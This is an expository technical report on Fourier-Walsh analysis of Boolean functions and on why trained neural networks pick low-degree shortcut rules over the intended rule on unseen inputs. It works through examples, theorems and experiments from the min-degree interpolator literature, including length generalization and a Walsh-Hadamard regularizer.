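# Boolean Function Analysis and the Choice Between Shortcut and Faithful Solutions in Trained Neural Networks

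## Boolean functions, their spectrum, and what counts as a shortcut

A Boolean function takes a string of n bits and returns a single bit. The analysis of Boolean functions, a branch of mathematics and theoretical computer science, studies these functions by writing them as weighted sums of parities, much as an engineer writes a sound as a sum of pure tones. The expansion goes back to Walsh in 1923. O'Donnell (2021), the field's standard textbook, dates its first use on Boolean functions to the 1950s, when engineers wanted to classify switching circuits, and its modern form to a 1988 paper by Kahn, Kalai and Linial. Researchers who study neural networks have since used it to find out which rule a network has learned when several rules fit its training data.

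A small example from *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) shows how that comes about. The inputs are strings of four bits, each +1 or −1, and the first bit is a pointer. When the pointer is +1, the right answer is the product of bits 2 and 3; when it is −1, the right answer is the product of bits 3 and 4. If bit 2 is +1 in every training example, a substitute rule that replaces the product of bits 2 and 3 with bit 3 alone also gets every training example right, because multiplying by +1 changes nothing. Once bit 2 varies again, the two rules disagree on the four strings that begin +1, −1.

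Training accuracy is the share of training examples on which a rule's answer matches the label. Both rules score 100% here. More data of the same kind would not distinguish them, and neither would holding back some examples as a test set, because only eight strings have bit 2 equal to +1 and the rules agree on all eight. Each of the eight unseen strings could receive either answer, so 256 Boolean rules have perfect training accuracy, and the choice among them has to depend on something other than the data.

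In practice that something is the training procedure. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It passes the input through layers, each of which computes weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels, for instance as the average squared difference. Gradient descent uses the gradient to find the small change to the weights that would lower the loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats, often many thousands of times. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. No part of this loop refers to the rule the designer had in mind. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general situation, in which two settings of the weights both score well on the training data but differ on the test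 data. Which one training produces, according to the paper, depends on the model's inductive bias, meaning its built-in tendency to learn some functions rather than others, and on accidents such as the random starting weights.

### The Fourier-Walsh expansion

For a set S of bit positions, the parity on S is the product of the bits in S:

χ_S(x) = ∏ xᵢ over all i in S, with χ_∅ = 1 for the empty set.

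It equals +1 when an even number of those bits are −1. There are 2ⁿ such sets, so there are 2ⁿ parities, and every function f on n bits has exactly one expansion

f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) χ_S(x).

The numbers f̂(S) are the Fourier coefficients of f, and together they form its spectrum. An expansion exists because, for any string a, the polynomial ∏ (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2 equals 1 at a and 0 at every other string. Multiplying this polynomial by f(a) and summing over all a gives f. Each variable appears in only one factor of the product, so expanding it gives a weighted sum of parities. The expansion is unique because the functions on n bits form a space of dimension 2ⁿ, so the 2ⁿ parities that span it must be a basis.

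A single coefficient is a correlation:

f̂(S) = E[f(x) χ_S(x)],

where E is the average over all 2ⁿ strings with equal weight. If f takes only the values +1 and −1, this is the share of inputs on which f and the parity agree minus the share on which they disagree. A coefficient of 1 therefore means that f is that parity, and 0 means that the parity predicts f no better than a coin. The formula works because the parities are orthonormal. Multiply two different parities and the shared bits square away, which leaves a parity on at least one bit, and that averages to zero.

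Parseval's identity follows from the same fact:

E[f(x)²] = Σ_S f̂(S)².

For a function with values ±1, the left side is 1, so the squared coefficients, called Fourier weights, add up to 1. For two functions f and g, the matching formula is E[f(x)g(x)] = Σ_S f̂(S)ĝ(S).

Apply this to the pointer example. The intended rule is

f = ½x₂x₃ + ½x₃x₄ + ½x₁x₂x₃ − ½x₁x₃x₄,

and the substitute is

g = ½x₃ + ½x₃x₄ + ½x₁x₃ − ½x₁x₃x₄.

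They share the terms x₃x₄ and x₁x₃x₄, so their correlation is ¼ + ¼ = ½. This is the fraction of strings on which they agree minus the fraction on which they disagree, so they agree on 12 of the 16 strings, as direct counting confirms.

The expansion also shows where the ambiguity comes from. Because bit 2 is +1 in every training example, the parities x₃ and x₂x₃ always have the same value there. The data therefore determine the sum of their two coefficients, here ½, but not how it is divided between them. The sixteen parities form eight such pairs, and how a network divides the eight sums determines which rule it has learned. The intended rule puts the ½ on x₂x₃, and the substitute puts it on x₃. A function that splits every sum evenly fits the training data just as well, but outputs 0 whenever bit 2 is −1.

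The polynomial expansion of f depends only on f, but interpreting its coefficients as correlations and using Parseval's identity both assume that every string is equally likely. Zhao (2026) stresses in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a different input distribution changes which parities are orthogonal and can change which features count as low-degree. The frozen bit is an extreme example, because two parities that are uncorrelated over all strings become identical over the training strings.

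### Degree, influence, sensitivity and noise stability

The degree of f is the size of the largest set with a nonzero coefficient:

deg(f) = max{|S| : f̂(S) ≠ 0}.

A tiny coefficient on a large set raises the degree as much as a big one would, so the weight at each degree, Wᵏ = Σ f̂(S)² over the sets S of size k, is usually more informative.

The influence of bit i is the probability that flipping it changes the output on a random input. In the spectrum it is the total weight on the sets that contain i:

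Infᵢ(f) = Σ f̂(S)² over all S containing i.

In the pointer rule, bit 2 appears in two terms of weight ¼, so its influence is ½. The substitute omits bit 2 and is wrong on exactly the unseen strings where flipping bit 2 changes the rule's output. These make up half of the unseen strings, consistent with the influence of ½.

Sensitivity, in this report, is the expected number of single-bit flips that change the output. It equals the sum of all the influences, and for that reason the literature also calls it total influence or average sensitivity. Each weight f̂(S)² enters that sum once for every bit in S, so

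I(f) = Σ_S |S| f̂(S)² = Σ_k k·Wᵏ.

For functions with values ±1, sensitivity is the average degree of the Fourier weight. It ranges from 0 for a constant function to n for the parity of all n bits, and equals 1 for a single bit, f(x) = xᵢ. A function can have high degree and low sensitivity. The OR of ten bits has degree 10, the highest possible, but O'Donnell's formula n·2¹⁻ⁿ gives it a sensitivity of about 0.02, because flipping any one bit almost never changes the output.

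Noise stability measures what happens when many bits may change at once. Draw a random string x and make a noisy copy y: keep each bit with probability ρ, and otherwise replace it with a fresh random bit. The noise stability of f at ρ is the correlation between the two outputs,

Stab_ρ(f) = E[f(x)f(y)] = Σ_S ρ^|S| f̂(S)².

The correlation is a power of ρ because the bits are independent. The average of xᵢyᵢ is ρ for each bit, so a parity on |S| bits keeps a correlation of ρ^|S|. Noise therefore shrinks high-degree terms more than low-degree ones. Some authors, including Abbe and colleagues, express the noise as a probability δ of flipping each bit, where ρ = 1 − 2δ. The slope of noise stability at ρ = 1 is the sensitivity, so the two measures carry the same information for very light noise.

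### Majority and parity of three bits

The majority function on three bits outputs whichever value occurs at least twice. We can compute its spectrum by hand by grouping the eight inputs by their number of +1 bits.

| Bits equal to +1 | Number of inputs | Majority | Parity | Flips that change the majority | Flips that change the parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | +1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
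| 1 | 3 | −1 | +1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 3 |

Start with a single bit. Bit 1 equals the majority on six of the eight inputs and differs on two, so its coefficient is (6 − 2)/8 = ½, and by symmetry bits 2 and 3 have the same coefficient. The product of any two bits agrees with the majority on four inputs and disagrees on four, which gives 0. The empty set gives 0 too, because the majority is +1 exactly half the time. The product of all three agrees on two inputs and disagrees on six, for a coefficient of −½. Hence

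Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2.

The four squared coefficients are ¼ each and sum to 1, as Parseval's identity requires. The degree is 3. Each bit has weight ¼ from its own term and ¼ from the triple product, so its influence is ½, and the sensitivity is 3 × ½ = 1.5. Counting from the table gives the same sensitivity. For six of the eight inputs, flipping either of two bits changes the output, and for the other two inputs, no single flip does, so the average is 12/8 = 1.5. The noise stability is ¾ρ + ¼ρ³.

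The parity of three bits, x₁x₂x₃, also has degree 3, but unlike the majority, it has all its Fourier weight on one set. Flipping any one bit of any input changes the output, so every bit has influence 1 and the sensitivity is 3. Its noise stability is ρ³. If each bit flips with probability 10%, then ρ is 0.8, and the output stays the same 86% of the time for the majority and 76% for the parity.

For learning, the most important difference between the two functions is how well some of the bits predict the output. Bit 1 alone matches the majority on 75% of inputs. For the parity, one or even two bits predict no better than chance, because every coefficient on fewer than three bits is zero. Gradient descent learns some rules easily because they can be partly predicted in this way, and has great difficulty with rules that can't, parities above all. Partial prediction also makes an approximate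 shortcut possible, since a network that has learned only to copy bit 1 already reaches that 75% accuracy on the majority.

### Shortcuts and misgeneralization

A shortcut is a learned function that agrees with the intended one on all or most of the training data and differs from it elsewhere. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which uses it slightly more narrowly to distinguish shortcuts from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted rule works on the training set but fails on new examples from the same source. A shortcut works on those examples too and fails only when the source changes, while the intended rule works in both cases. One of the paper's examples is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital,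 for example from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's rate of pneumonia.

Their toy example can also be described with bit strings. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once stars and moons could appear anywhere. With one bit for top or bottom and another for left or right, the location rule is a parity of two bits. The network still learned this rule instead of shape, so what counts as simple depends on how the input is presented to the network and how the network is built. They note that a convolutional network would have prevented this shortcut because its design treats all positions in an image alike. A companion article for general readers, The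 Gradient's *Shortcuts* (2020), concludes that both rules were valid under the training setup, so there was no reason to expect the network to use shape; people expect it to because they classify by shape themselves.

Misgeneralization is competent behavior outside the training data that follows a rule other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned to reach a coin in a fixed place. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent may still navigate skillfully to the wrong spot. Shah and colleagues compared misgeneralization with incompetence more cleanly, using an agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order and had learned to follow an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong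 order, it followed that partner expertly and accumulated penalties.

An error rate alone does not always distinguish these two kinds of failure. In the pointer example, the substitute is wrong on four of the eight unseen strings, and a network that answered at random would also be wrong on about four. The substitute's errors follow a pattern, though. It is right on every unseen string whose pointer is −1 and wrong on every one whose pointer is +1, and its spectrum has only four terms.

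The words "or most" in the definition of a shortcut also matter, because a shortcut can persist despite some contrary data. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always about. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept gathering shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Its training had contained evidence against "always prefer shields", since only apples earned a reward, but preferring shields lost too little reward in 25 steps for the agent to learn otherwise. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200. A frozen bit is the limiting case, in which the training data contain no evidence against the shortcut.

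### Two senses of faithful

A faithful solution is a learned function that equals the intended one on every input. A structurally faithful solution must also reach the output through the intended intermediate steps. The pointer rule suggests reading the pointer, selecting two bits and multiplying them. A network that instead stored the sixteen answers would be faithful, but not structurally faithful.

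The spectrum is relevant only to the weaker sense. Two networks that give the same output on every string have the same 2ⁿ coefficients, even if they work differently inside, so Fourier analysis of their outputs can't tell them apart. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this exactly with two small networks of noisy parity units, one with feedback loops and one a simple chain. At a fixed delay, their outputs depend on their inputs in the same way, so no number of input-output trials can show which is which. Reading a single interior unit gives 20 to 1 odds on which network it is after about 17 trials.

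The same happens in trained networks. He et al. trained 30 recurrent networks to report the running parity of a bit sequence, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find which hidden units carried the parity, they replaced the activity of a set of units with values from a run on a different sequence and checked whether the output switched to that sequence's parity. The size of the smallest set that switched the output differed among the networks.

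*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) argues that the difference between a shortcut and a faithful solution can matter even when the outputs are right. Its central example is a network that takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns a color, so one picture shows the network's entire behavior. The network draws a symmetrical skull flawlessly, but conventional training has left it with separate, entangled pathways for the two halves, and small changes to the weights make the picture asymmetrical. This structure could cause problems when someone modifies the network or trains it further, though the skull example is weak evidence about how often that happens in practice.

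Structural faithfulness is also harder to define than it sounds. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two bits, then searched exhaustively for explanations of how it did so. XOR can be decomposed in several natural ways, such as "one or the other, and not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They tested two candidate algorithms, and both matched the network's internal states perfectly under the field's usual causal test, each in several different places. Even for a network this small, whether "it uses the intended steps" depends on which algorithm is named and how neurons are mapped to its variables, and passing the test does not necessarily rule out a competing explanation. Whether a network equals its target function on every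 input does not depend on those choices.

### Why bit strings

That last point is much of the reason researchers work with bits. For 20 bits there are 1,048,576 possible inputs. A computer can run a trained network on every one, so researchers can check whether the network is faithful by going through the full list of outputs. The fast Walsh–Hadamard transform then computes the full spectrum from those outputs with about n·2ⁿ additions and subtractions, or about 21 million for n = 20. Longer strings have too many possible inputs to run them all, but each coefficient is an average over inputs, so 10,000 random strings are enough to estimate any chosen coefficient to within a few hundredths.

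The other reason is that the intended rule is known exactly, which is not true of most real tasks, such as recognizing a cow. Geirhos and colleagues observe that for complex problems the intended solution is mostly impossible to formalize, which is why people turn to machine learning. With bits, the researcher writes the rule down, chooses which strings to withhold, and can identify which rule would have produced each wrong answer.

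The drawback is that uniformly random bits do not resemble natural data such as photographs or sentences. A photograph on a computer is also a string of bits, and the function from photographs to labels has a spectrum, but the structure of that function is far harder to describe. Abbe and colleagues make the same point about handwritten digits, a much simpler case.

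## Which rule a network picks when the training data fit several

When part of input space never appears in training, many functions, called interpolators, match every training label. The flexibility of neural networks does not explain which one training reaches, because even histograms can approximate any function, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out. For bit strings, to a first approximation, gradient training tends toward the interpolator with the least weight on parities of many bits.

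### Freezing one bit

The first evidence came from the simplest kind of unseen domain. In their 2022 work on pointer rules, Abbe and colleagues kept one bit, number k, at +1 throughout training and let it vary afterwards. As in the four-bit example, training cannot distinguish a parity that contains bit k from the same parity without it, and they conjectured that networks use the smaller of the two. In that case training on f produces f₋ₖ, a copy of f that treats bit k as +1 whatever its real value. The two functions differ by

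f(x) − f₋ₖ(x) = (xₖ − 1) Σ f̂(S) χ_{S∖k}(x), over all S containing k.

The factor (xₖ − 1)² is 0 half the time and 4 half the time, so it averages 2. The parities are orthonormal, so the mean squared difference is twice the total weight on sets that contain k, and

½ E[(f(x) − f₋ₖ(x))²] = Infₖ(f).

The predicted error after freezing a bit is that bit's influence on the target, which can be computed without training a network. One experiment tested this with an 11-bit rule in which three pointer bits select a window of up to three of the other eight bits, and the answer is the majority vote in the window. Each of the eight bits was frozen in turn, three kinds of network were trained, and each run was repeated 40 times. Two of the networks were a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit takes input from all units of the previous layer, and a Transformer, the architecture behind current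 language models, which relates parts of the input through attention. For both, the error was close to the influence, whichever bit was frozen. The errors of the third, an image-recognition design called MLP-Mixer, followed the same trend but with an offset.

The learned coefficients show why. The target has a coefficient of 0.1875 on x₆, but because bit 6 is frozen, x₆ is indistinguishable from a constant in the training data. The MLP and the Transformer moved nearly all of that coefficient to the constant term. The Mixer used the constant and x₆ about equally.

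A network could plausibly learn a rule other than the lowest-degree one, which does poorly by squared error. In the four-bit pointer example, the low-degree substitute rule has a squared error of ½, while the function that splits every ambiguous sum evenly has an error of ¼. Among functions that fit the training data exactly, the even-splitting function also has the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

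When xₖ is always 1 in the training data, the constant term and the weight on xₖ receive identical gradients, so ordinary linear regression gives them equal shares if both start near zero. Abbe and colleagues trained linear neural networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear function between them, on the target 1 + 2x₁ − 3x₂ + … + 12x₁₁. As they added layers or shrank the starting weights, the error moved from the value for an even split to the influence of the fixed bit. For x₁₁ those values are 30.25 and 144, so the move toward low degree made the error almost five times as large.

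### The min-degree interpolator

A frozen bit is a special case. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, an extended version of a 2023 conference paper, let the unseen domain U be any set of strings. The network sees every string outside U and fits them all, and the researchers then measure its error on U. They call this setting generalization on the unseen. Because it removes sampling error and training error from the picture, the only thing left to study is the choice among interpolators:

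F(f, U) = { g : g(x) = f(x) for every x outside U }.

Here g can take any real value, as a network's output can. Two interpolators can differ only by a function that is zero on every training string. If bit xₖ is frozen at 1, these functions are the multiples of 1 − xₖ. If the target is XOR, written x₀x₁, and training never includes (−1, −1), they are the multiples of (1 − x₀)(1 − x₁), which is zero unless both bits are −1.

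To rank the interpolators, the paper lists the Fourier weight of each at every degree, highest first:

DegP(g) = (Wⁿ, Wⁿ⁻¹, …, W¹, W⁰).

A function's degree profile lists the sum of its squared Fourier coefficients at each degree, from the highest degree to the lowest. For example, the majority of three bits has the profile (¼, 0, ¾, 0). One profile is smaller than another if its entry is lower at the first place where they differ. The min-degree interpolator is the function with the smallest profile among those that fit the training data.

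Comparing profiles can distinguish functions that have the same degree. Suppose two bits are always equal in training and the target is their sum, xᵢ + xⱼ. The function 2xᵢ fits equally well and also has degree 1, but its weight at degree 1 is 4, while the target's is 2. The target is therefore the min-degree interpolator, so a low-degree bias would give the faithful solution.

There is never a tie. Take two interpolators g and h with the same profile. Their average also fits the training data, and its weight at degree k is

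Wᵏ − ¼ Σ (ĝ(S) − ĥ(S))², over the sets S of size k.

If g and h differ anywhere, their average has less weight at some degree and no more weight at any other, so neither g nor h has the smallest profile. Therefore, only one function can have the smallest profile.

On XOR, the min-degree interpolator can be far from the true function. Any interpolator that uses only the two relevant bits has the form x₀x₁ + c(1 − x₀)(1 − x₁), so its coefficient on x₀x₁ is 1 + c. Setting c = −1 removes that term and gives the min-degree interpolator, x₀ + x₁ − 1.

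| x₀ | x₁ | In training? | XOR, x₀x₁ | x₀ + x₁ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | +1 | −3 |

On the withheld pattern, the substitute outputs −3 where the correct value is +1, giving a squared error of 16. A network that output 0 there would have an error of 1. The substitute's sign is also wrong on this pattern, because x₀ + x₁ − 1 is negative whenever at least one bit is −1. With −1 standing for "true", the network used as a classifier has therefore learned OR instead of XOR.

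### Two models in which the bias is provable

Abbe and colleagues proved that certain models reach the min-degree interpolator. Their most general theorem concerns random features models, which are two-layer networks in which training adjusts only the second layer:

f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

The first-layer weights wᵢ and bᵢ are random Gaussian numbers with variance 1/n and never change. The activation function σ is the nonlinear step in each unit. Gradient descent on the squared loss starts from aᵢ = 0.

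The theorem makes three assumptions. First, the target depends on a fixed number P of bits while the total number n grows. Second, the unseen domain consists of all strings with certain patterns on those P bits. Third, the activation is "strongly expressive", which means that its growth rate is bounded and that, for every k up to P, a random unit's squared coefficient on each set of k bits averages at least order n⁻ᵏ. Under these assumptions, as the number of units N goes to infinity, the learned function approaches, with high probability, the min-degree interpolator plus an error that vanishes as n grows.

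The proof rests on the spectrum of the random units. Their squared coefficients shrink like n⁻ᵏ, so a large parity is only a faint component of each unit, and building that parity out of such units takes large second-layer weights. Gradient descent from zero reaches the interpolator that needs the smallest Σ aᵢ². Translated into the spectrum, this is the interpolator g that minimizes

Σₖ cₖ nᵏ Wᵏ(g),

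where the cₖ stay between fixed positive bounds. For large n, a given amount of weight at degree k costs more than any fixed amount at lower degrees. Minimizing the sum therefore means minimizing the highest-degree weight first, then the next, which is exactly the order of the degree profile.

In a rough calculation for XOR on n bits, with every cₖ set to 1, the true rule has a penalty of n² and the substitute has a penalty of 2n + 1. The mixture of the two with the lowest penalty gives the true rule a share of (2n + 1)/(n + 1)², which falls from 56% for 2 bits to 12% for 15 and 5% for 40. Abbe and colleagues call this share "leakage", and it stays above zero for any finite n.

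Their other main theorem covers diagonal linear networks, in which the coefficient of each bit is a product of one weight per layer:

f(x) = b + Σᵢ (wᵢ⁽¹⁾ wᵢ⁽²⁾ ⋯ wᵢ⁽ᴸ⁾) xᵢ, with L ≥ 2.

The target is linear, bit k is +1 throughout training, and the starting parameters are uniformly random between −α and α. Training uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For any ε > 0, if α is small enough, then with probability 1 the training loss goes to zero and the learned coefficient on xₖ stays below ε. The deeper the network, the larger α can be.

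The proof relies on b learning faster than the product of the k-th weights. Both contribute to the constant that the network has to learn. The gradient acts on b directly, but its effect on each weight is multiplied by all the other weights in the product. With three layers and weights of 0.1, that factor is 0.01. So b supplies nearly the whole constant before the product grows much. After that, the remaining gap only shrinks and never changes sign, which leaves the product almost nothing to contribute. In ordinary linear regression, the frozen bit's weight isn't a product, so it learns as fast as b and the two share the constant.

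The paper proves a similar result for two-layer fully connected linear networks, under a condition on the starting weights, and conjectures it for deeper ones. None of these theorems covers the networks people usually train, which learn their own features for a nonlinear rule. The features are fixed in the random features model, and the only choice in the linear models is between a single bit and a constant.

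### Experiments on 15 bits

For networks the theorems don't cover, the evidence is experimental. Abbe and colleagues tested three target functions on 15-bit strings, short enough that they could train on every string outside the unseen domain. They then measured the network's Fourier coefficients over the whole space, which directly identifies the interpolator it learned.

| Target | Withheld strings | Min-degree interpolator | Its output on withheld strings |
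|---|---|---|---|
| x₀x₁ − 1.25x₁x₂ + 1.5x₀x₂ | x₀x₁x₂ = −1 | x₂ − 1.25x₀ + 1.5x₁ | the exact negative of the target |
| x₀x₁ | x₀ = x₁ = −1 | x₀ + x₁ − 1 | −3 instead of +1 |
| sum of the 15 products of three neighboring bits, arranged in a circle | x₀ = x₁ = x₂ = −1 | the same sum, with x₀x₁x₂ replaced by x₀x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₀x₂ − x₀ − x₁ − x₂ + 1 | too high by 8 |

The first target gives a clear case of misgeneralization. It is a weighted sum of products of two bits. In training, x₀x₁ always equals x₂, and the other two products also equal single bits, so a weighted sum of single bits fits the training data equally well. On the withheld half of the strings, each product equals the negative of its corresponding bit, so this substitute has the right magnitude but the wrong sign on every string. The third target is unchanged by a rotation of the circle, but its min-degree interpolator is not,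 so this target tests whether a network would give up some symmetry for a lower degree.

They trained four architectures and ran each experiment ten times. The architectures were a random features model, an encoder-only Transformer (in which every position can attend to every other), an MLP with four hidden layers, and a two-layer mean-field network, whose scaling lets the first layer change substantially during training. On all three targets, the Transformer and the random features model learned functions very close to the min-degree interpolator. The MLP and the mean-field network also tended toward it but kept part of the target's high-degree term.

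A leaky solution mixes the coefficients of the shortcut and the true rule, but it can still give the same answers as the shortcut. In the XOR example, a network with a share α of the true rule outputs −3 + 4α on the withheld pattern, which has the correct sign only when α exceeds ¾. Abbe and colleagues varied the MLP's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and found that larger rates increased the leakage. At every rate they could train with, α stayed below ½, so the output remained below −1.

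The Transformer's result was less clear in a larger version of the XOR experiment, with 40 bits in total and 32,768 random training strings. The random features model leaked less than it had with 15 bits, as its theorem predicts. The researchers report that the other three architectures, including the Transformer, leaked about as much as before. They also trained all four on the majority of three voters, with no training example in which the first two both voted −1. The min-degree interpolator there is (x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2. When the first two voters both vote −1, it outputs 2x₃ − 1, so the third voter alone decides the sign. None of the networks recovered majority, even though majority treats the three voters alike and the interpolator doesn't.

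### Where the bias weakens or disappears

The proof implies some exceptions. With the squared activation σ(z) = z², for example, the squared coefficients of single bits and pairs of bits in a random unit are both of order n⁻². A pair is therefore no harder to represent than a single bit, so nothing favors replacing the pair.

The ReLU activation, which outputs its input when positive and 0 otherwise, is an intermediate case. A ReLU unit contains an odd parity of three or more bits only as strongly as a parity of one more bit, so the model gains no advantage by replacing a product of four bits with a product of three. Abbe and colleagues tested this on x₀x₁x₂ + x₀x₃x₄x₅ with x₀ frozen at +1. A random features model with ReLU replaced x₀x₁x₂ with x₁x₂, but divided the other term equally between x₃x₄x₅ and x₀x₃x₄x₅. With the activation (1 + z)⁶, which satisfies the theorem's condition, the model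 dropped x₀ from both terms.

Adding irrelevant input bits can change which rule a Transformer learns. When the input had only four bits and the target was their parity, with one bit frozen, the Transformer almost recovered the true rule. When the input also included a few random bits with no bearing on the answer, the coefficient of the true term fell rapidly. Abbe and colleagues connect this to work by Zhou and colleagues, who trained Transformers on the AND of all their input bits. The result was not the min-degree interpolator, and Zhou and colleagues conjectured that it was the shortest program in a language designed to express what Transformers compute easily. Abbe and colleagues regard such cases as boundary effects, which seems fair for practical tasks, where most of an input is usually irrelevant to any one answer.

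The design of the attention mechanism can also remove the bias. With causal attention, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, as in most text-generating models. Abbe and colleagues trained such Transformers on the parity of two bits out of 16, with one of the two frozen, and varied the positions of those two bits.

| Target | Frozen bit | Leakage without position information | Leakage with position information |
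|---|---|---|---|
| x₀x₁ | x₀ | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| x₀x₁ | x₁ | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| x₂x₈ | x₂ | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| x₂x₈ | x₈ | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| x₁₄x₁₅ | x₁₄ | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| x₁₄x₁₅ | x₁₅ | 0.47 | 0.01 |

"Position information" here means learned position embeddings, which mark where each bit sits in the string. Without them, two placements broke the pattern, but the networks did not learn the intended rule in those cases either. When the frozen bit changes to −1, a leakage of α multiplies the output by 1 − 2α, whereas the intended rule multiplies it by −1. Leakages of 0.55 and 0.47 give factors of −0.10 and 0.06, so the network's output is close to zero on average. No theory yet explains why these placements behave differently.

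The largest exception to the min-degree rule involves inputs that can take more than two values. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024) studies such inputs. For example, suppose a model is trained on multiplication, x₁·x₂, using only examples in which at least one factor is 1. The function x₁ + x₂ − 1 fits all of them and has a lower degree, but it gives 6 for 3 × 4 instead of 12. With integer inputs, random features models don't reliably learn the lower-degree function, and the Transformers in the paper's experiments sometimes learned a min-degree solution and sometimes a higher-degree one.

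The bias toward the min-degree interpolator can fail when inputs take more than two values. In one exactly solvable counterexample, the target is the constant 1, the first coordinate is always 1 in training, and the other coordinates take at least three values each. The min-degree interpolator is the constant 1, but a random features model with activation (1 + z)² converges to ⅖x₁ + ⅗. The proof for ±1 inputs uses xᵢ² = 1 to keep the penalties on different parities separate, and with three or more values these penalties interact. The bias returns if the inputs are complex roots of unity, which generalize ±1 to more than two values, or if the random first-layer weights shrink toward zero.

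These limits matter because some later theory builds on the bias. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025), for example, treats the bias as established for Boolean inputs and examines what kind of internal representation would follow.

### Why networks fail on longer inputs

Networks that solve a problem at one length often fail at a greater length, and for parity the min-degree interpolator explains exactly why. A string can be longer because it has more positions, or because it has more −1s in the same number of positions. The second sense is natural for parity because multiplying by +1 changes nothing, so only the −1s affect the product. Anil and colleagues found both kinds of length generalization difficult for language models.

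The frozen-bit result also holds when many bits are frozen. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) treats a short string as a long one whose extra positions hold a constant value, say +1. Fixing those positions at +1 in any interpolator leaves its outputs on the training strings unchanged, and makes its degree profile smaller if it used those positions. The min-degree interpolator therefore ignores them, and fails whenever the target depends on them.

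Abbe and colleagues suppose that the training set contains every string with at most r bits equal to −1, and no others. Among any r + 1 bits of a training string, at least one is +1, so the product of (xᵢ − 1) over those bits is zero. Expanding this product expresses the parity of the r + 1 bits (their product) in terms of parities of fewer bits. Repeating the step replaces every parity on more than r bits with parities on at most r bits. The resulting expression is unique because there are exactly as many parities on at most r bits as there are training strings. This holds for any labels, including random ones, so fitting such data never requires a parity on more than r bits.

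Now let the target be the parity of four bits, with r = 2. Training covers 11 of the 16 strings. If w is the number of −1s, the degree-2 substitute is

1 − 2w + 2w(w − 1).

| −1s in the string (w) | Strings | True parity | Substitute | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | +7 | 64 |
| 4 | 1 | +1 | +17 | 256 |

The errors add up to 4 × 64 + 256 = 512, an average of 32 per string across all 16. A function that always outputs 0 has an error of 1 per string. The substitute's sign is wrong on the four strings with three −1s and right on the string with four, so its classification accuracy is still 75%.

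The paper's theorem gives a lower bound on this error. For a parity of k bits, the mean squared error of the min-degree interpolator exceeds the square of the binomial coefficient C(k − 1, r). Here the bound is C(3, 2)² = 9, while the true error is 32. The bound is lower because it counts only the substitute's constant term, which is 3. The substitute also has a coefficient of −2 on each of four bits and 1 on each of six pairs, and it lacks the parity term, whose coefficient is 1. The squares of these coefficients sum to 9 + 16 + 6 + 1 = 32.

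The bound is loose but grows quickly. With 15 bits and training strings that contain up to ten −1s, the data cover 94% of all strings, yet the bound is 1,001², or about a million. A practical network need not follow the polynomial that far. Abbe and colleagues trained an MLP on the 15-bit parity, using strings with at most r −1s for r between 6 and 10, and also using all strings. As r decreased, the coefficient on the full parity shrank and the coefficients at low degrees grew. An exact min-degree interpolator would have no weight on the full parity at any r below 15, so the gradual decline is the same leakage the MLP showed earlier. The paper also uses the effect in a training schedule, the Degree-Curriculum algorithm, which starts with strings that contain few −1s and adds strings with more in stages.

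### Countering the bias

If low degree is the wrong criterion for choosing a rule, one remedy is to add a different criterion to the loss. *A Scalable Walsh-Hadamard Regularizer to Overcome the Low-degree Spectral Bias* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2023) penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the network's Fourier coefficients, which favors functions with few nonzero coefficients, whatever their degree.

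Computing the full transform exactly requires the network's output on all 2ⁿ strings at every training step, which is infeasible beyond about 20 bits. HashWH instead draws a random table of zeros and ones with n rows and b columns, and evaluates the network only on the strings (in 0/1 form) that are sums, modulo 2, of those columns. The transform of these 2ᵇ outputs has 2ᵇ entries, each the sum of a group of the original coefficients. HashWH penalizes the absolute values of these entries. Two large coefficients of opposite sign can fall in the same group and cancel, so the method draws a new table at every step. With 50 bits and b = 10, each step needs 1,024 extra evaluations instead of about 10¹⁵.

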